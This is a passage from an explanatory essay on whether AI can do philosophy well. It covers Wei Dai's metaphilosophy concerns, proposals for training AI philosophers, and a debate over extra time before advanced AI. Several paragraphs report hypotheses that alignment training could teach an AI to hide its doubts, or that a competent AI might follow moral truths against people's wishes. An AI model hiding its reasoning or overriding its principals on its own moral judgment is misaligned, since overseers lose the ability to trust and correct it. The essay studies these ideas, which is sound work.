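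This criticism is a stronger objection to sealed deliberation than to metaphilosophy. If people reason badly without feedback, spending a thousand years in a house with a library is a poor plan whether or not anyone has a theory of reasoning. Ana can check a harvest forecast against the harvest, but she can't determine by experiment how much weight to give crabs.

If philosophy has no right method, an AI can't discover one for us. Another commenter took this as a reason to do the work sooner, since people would have to decide which methods they endorse before handing philosophical questions to agents smarter than themselves.

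A third reply was that people can improve their reasoning without first finding its foundations. They can use their current views about how people should act and think to do better philosophy, then use that philosophy to revise those views. Similarly, programmers use an early version of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, to build a better version.

Dai said he would take whatever he could get, but wanted a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, because people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second one behind. Many professional philosophers would take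 both boxes. Dai considers this a mistake, and they would say the same about taking only one. A programmer can run a new compiler to see whether it works, but Dai and the philosophers have no agreed test of who is right. Without one, a person who bootstraps from a mistaken view may only become better at defending it.

The view that philosophy is an ordinary discipline gives some support to the claim that it doesn't need a special theory of good reasoning. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, much like mathematics. Mathematicians made progress for centuries before they had a precise theory of proof. But they agreed about most proofs, whereas philosophers still disagree about most of the questions Ana would have to answer.

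### Could AI become good at philosophy?

AI might learn to reason well about philosophy even if people can't write a theory of how to do it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that fails, the post argues, AIs will probably get closer to them than humans do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, but they still gained some philosophical knowledge, and developers could aim for it directly.

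The post proposes that human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, regardless of whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Training on these grades should produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the graders, since recognising good philosophy is usually easier than producing it. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on.

The weakness is that any flaw in the grading can also compound from one generation of graders to the next. Suppose each generation slightly overrates elegant arguments, making the next generation's taste for elegance 5% stronger. After twenty generations, that taste would be more than two and a half times as strong. In a Forethought interview on handing moral decisions to AI, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The interview also covered whether people could tell that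 an AI was better at philosophy than they are.

Under Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules for reasoning. Some might trust intuitions more, and others might prefer simpler theories. They would see which rules worked best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the successful AIs about questions that nobody can check, so the plan wouldn't require anyone to grade philosophy.

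This would probably expose an AI that reasons carelessly, but it wouldn't distinguish between two AIs that forecast equally well and disagree about crabs. The post accepts that the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and that careful reasoning may only make mistaken views more consistent. It suggests looking for answers that several different methods agree on. But the AIs all learned from much the same human writing, which makes such agreement weaker evidence.

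Dai has become more worried that AI will be worse at philosophy than at other things. Developers train AI on huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and Dai points out that philosophy offers neither. An AI might become better at making bad arguments sound convincing than at finding good ones, in which case it would slow philosophy down. More hopefully, Dai has acknowledged that philosophy might advance faster than science because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. But without experiments, mistakes in philosophy may also take longer to show up.

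Even a helpful AI could produce more philosophy than a person can judge. Dai describes the arguments on a question as a tree, where each argument has replies and those replies have further replies. If every argument has three replies, the twentieth round of replies alone contains about 3.5 billion arguments. If Ana read one a minute without sleeping, she would need more than 6,000 years. Her computer can choose which branches to show her, but choosing well requires the philosophical judgement that the designers were hoping to get from her. Dai considers it "enormously risky" to transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or making AI competent at philosophy by itself, even if the AI remains under human control.

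Training an AI to serve people might also make it a worse philosopher. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, another of Dai's posts, starts from the fact that nobody has settled what values are. A competent philosopher should therefore be uncertain about what they are, and an AI with that uncertainty can't be sure that it ought to serve human wishes. If objective moral truths exist, for instance, it might have to follow them even when they conflict with people's wishes. Training the AI to be sure of its loyalty may teach it to avoid this line of thought, to adopt a strong anti-realism that removes the doubt, or to hide its doubts.

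If Dai is right, an AI that helps Ana think about animals could lean toward anti-realism for reasons unrelated to the arguments. A reply to the post suggests dividing the work among separate systems. One would do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, others would plan on behalf of people, and simple tools would follow instructions. The reply's writer wasn't sure this would remove the conflict.

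Another participant in these discussions gave a 30% to 40% chance that superintelligent AI, assuming it was already trying to do what people wanted, would by default be competent enough at philosophy to avoid causing an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog gave 60% on a different question, which was about what people could build in principle. Someone optimistic about that might still expect the first superintelligent AIs to be poor philosophers.

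### Is "good enough" good enough?

Some of Dai's critics think he sets the standard too high. The commenter who recommended building institutions thought that most of the worst futures come from trying to maximise some idea of the good, and that people can avoid them by applying ordinary decent values. Another guessed that securing 80% to 90% of the future's value, through a mix of philosophy, politics and trade between people with different values, would be much easier than securing all of it. That critic still wanted somebody to work on narrower questions in metaphilosophy.

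The difficulty for a specified deliberation process is knowing which decisions allow a margin of error. If Ana gives crabs 20% too little weight, most of the future's value may survive. If she wrongly concludes that some kinds of mind can't suffer, and the AI creates trillions of them to do its work, the result could be terrible even if she was right about everything else. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that AIs only somewhat better than the best human philosophers would probably still lose most of the value the future could have.

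Dai and the philosopher Will MacAskill disagreed about a related question, how much extra time would help. MacAskill argued that time has rapidly diminishing returns. If the period in which AI rapidly improves itself would last six months, stretching it to a year should do at least as much good as stretching ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. Dai replied that several problems may all need correct solutions. As an illustration, he took

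f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

as the chance of solving one problem after x years, and f(x)⁴ as the chance of solving four.

| Extra years | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With one problem to solve, the second decade helps half as much as the first, while with four it helps slightly more. In Dai's example, going from six months to a year adds only about one percentage point to the chance of solving all four, while going from ten years to twenty adds 27 points. The result depends on treating the problems as independent and counting three solutions out of four as a failure. If a single insight solved several problems, or if a partial solution kept much of the value, MacAskill's view would be closer to the truth.

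Dai's list of neglected problems in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) includes metaphilosophy, flaws in CEV, and intentional or unintentional manipulation of people by AI. The list suggests that he expects many of these problems to matter at once. A commenter on the post proposed ranking them by whether anyone can tell a plausible story in which AI is aligned in the ordinary sense and the unsolved problem still causes a catastrophe. The longer a problem goes without such a story, the commenter argued, the less likely it is to matter. It is easy to tell such a story about value drift, in which an obedient AI acts on Ana's corrupted answer, but that ease is weak evidence that the events are likely.

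In the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai said his first choice was still to pause AI development, ideally until people are much smarter and understand philosophical reasoning better. His second choice included making AI better at philosophy, but he feared that developers wouldn't manage it in time, or would make an AI that only seemed competent and trust it too much. He said Christiano had acknowledged some of his objections and tried to answer them, but he wasn't convinced the answers worked.

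A sceptic in the same discussion thought AI companies would ignore even a complete theory of metaphilosophy, because using it wouldn't be profitable. This is close to Christiano's point in 2018 that indifference is a bigger obstacle than ignorance. Dai has complained that the companies' alignment teams have almost no professional philosophers, and compared this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

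Dai has since suggested in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) that AIs might help to bring about the pause. If they were good enough at strategy, they might realise that they weren't good enough at philosophy or alignment to improve themselves safely. Dai warns that this could backfire if the AIs weren't aligned. The idea also depends on the AIs judging their own philosophical ability correctly, which people have no reliable way to check.
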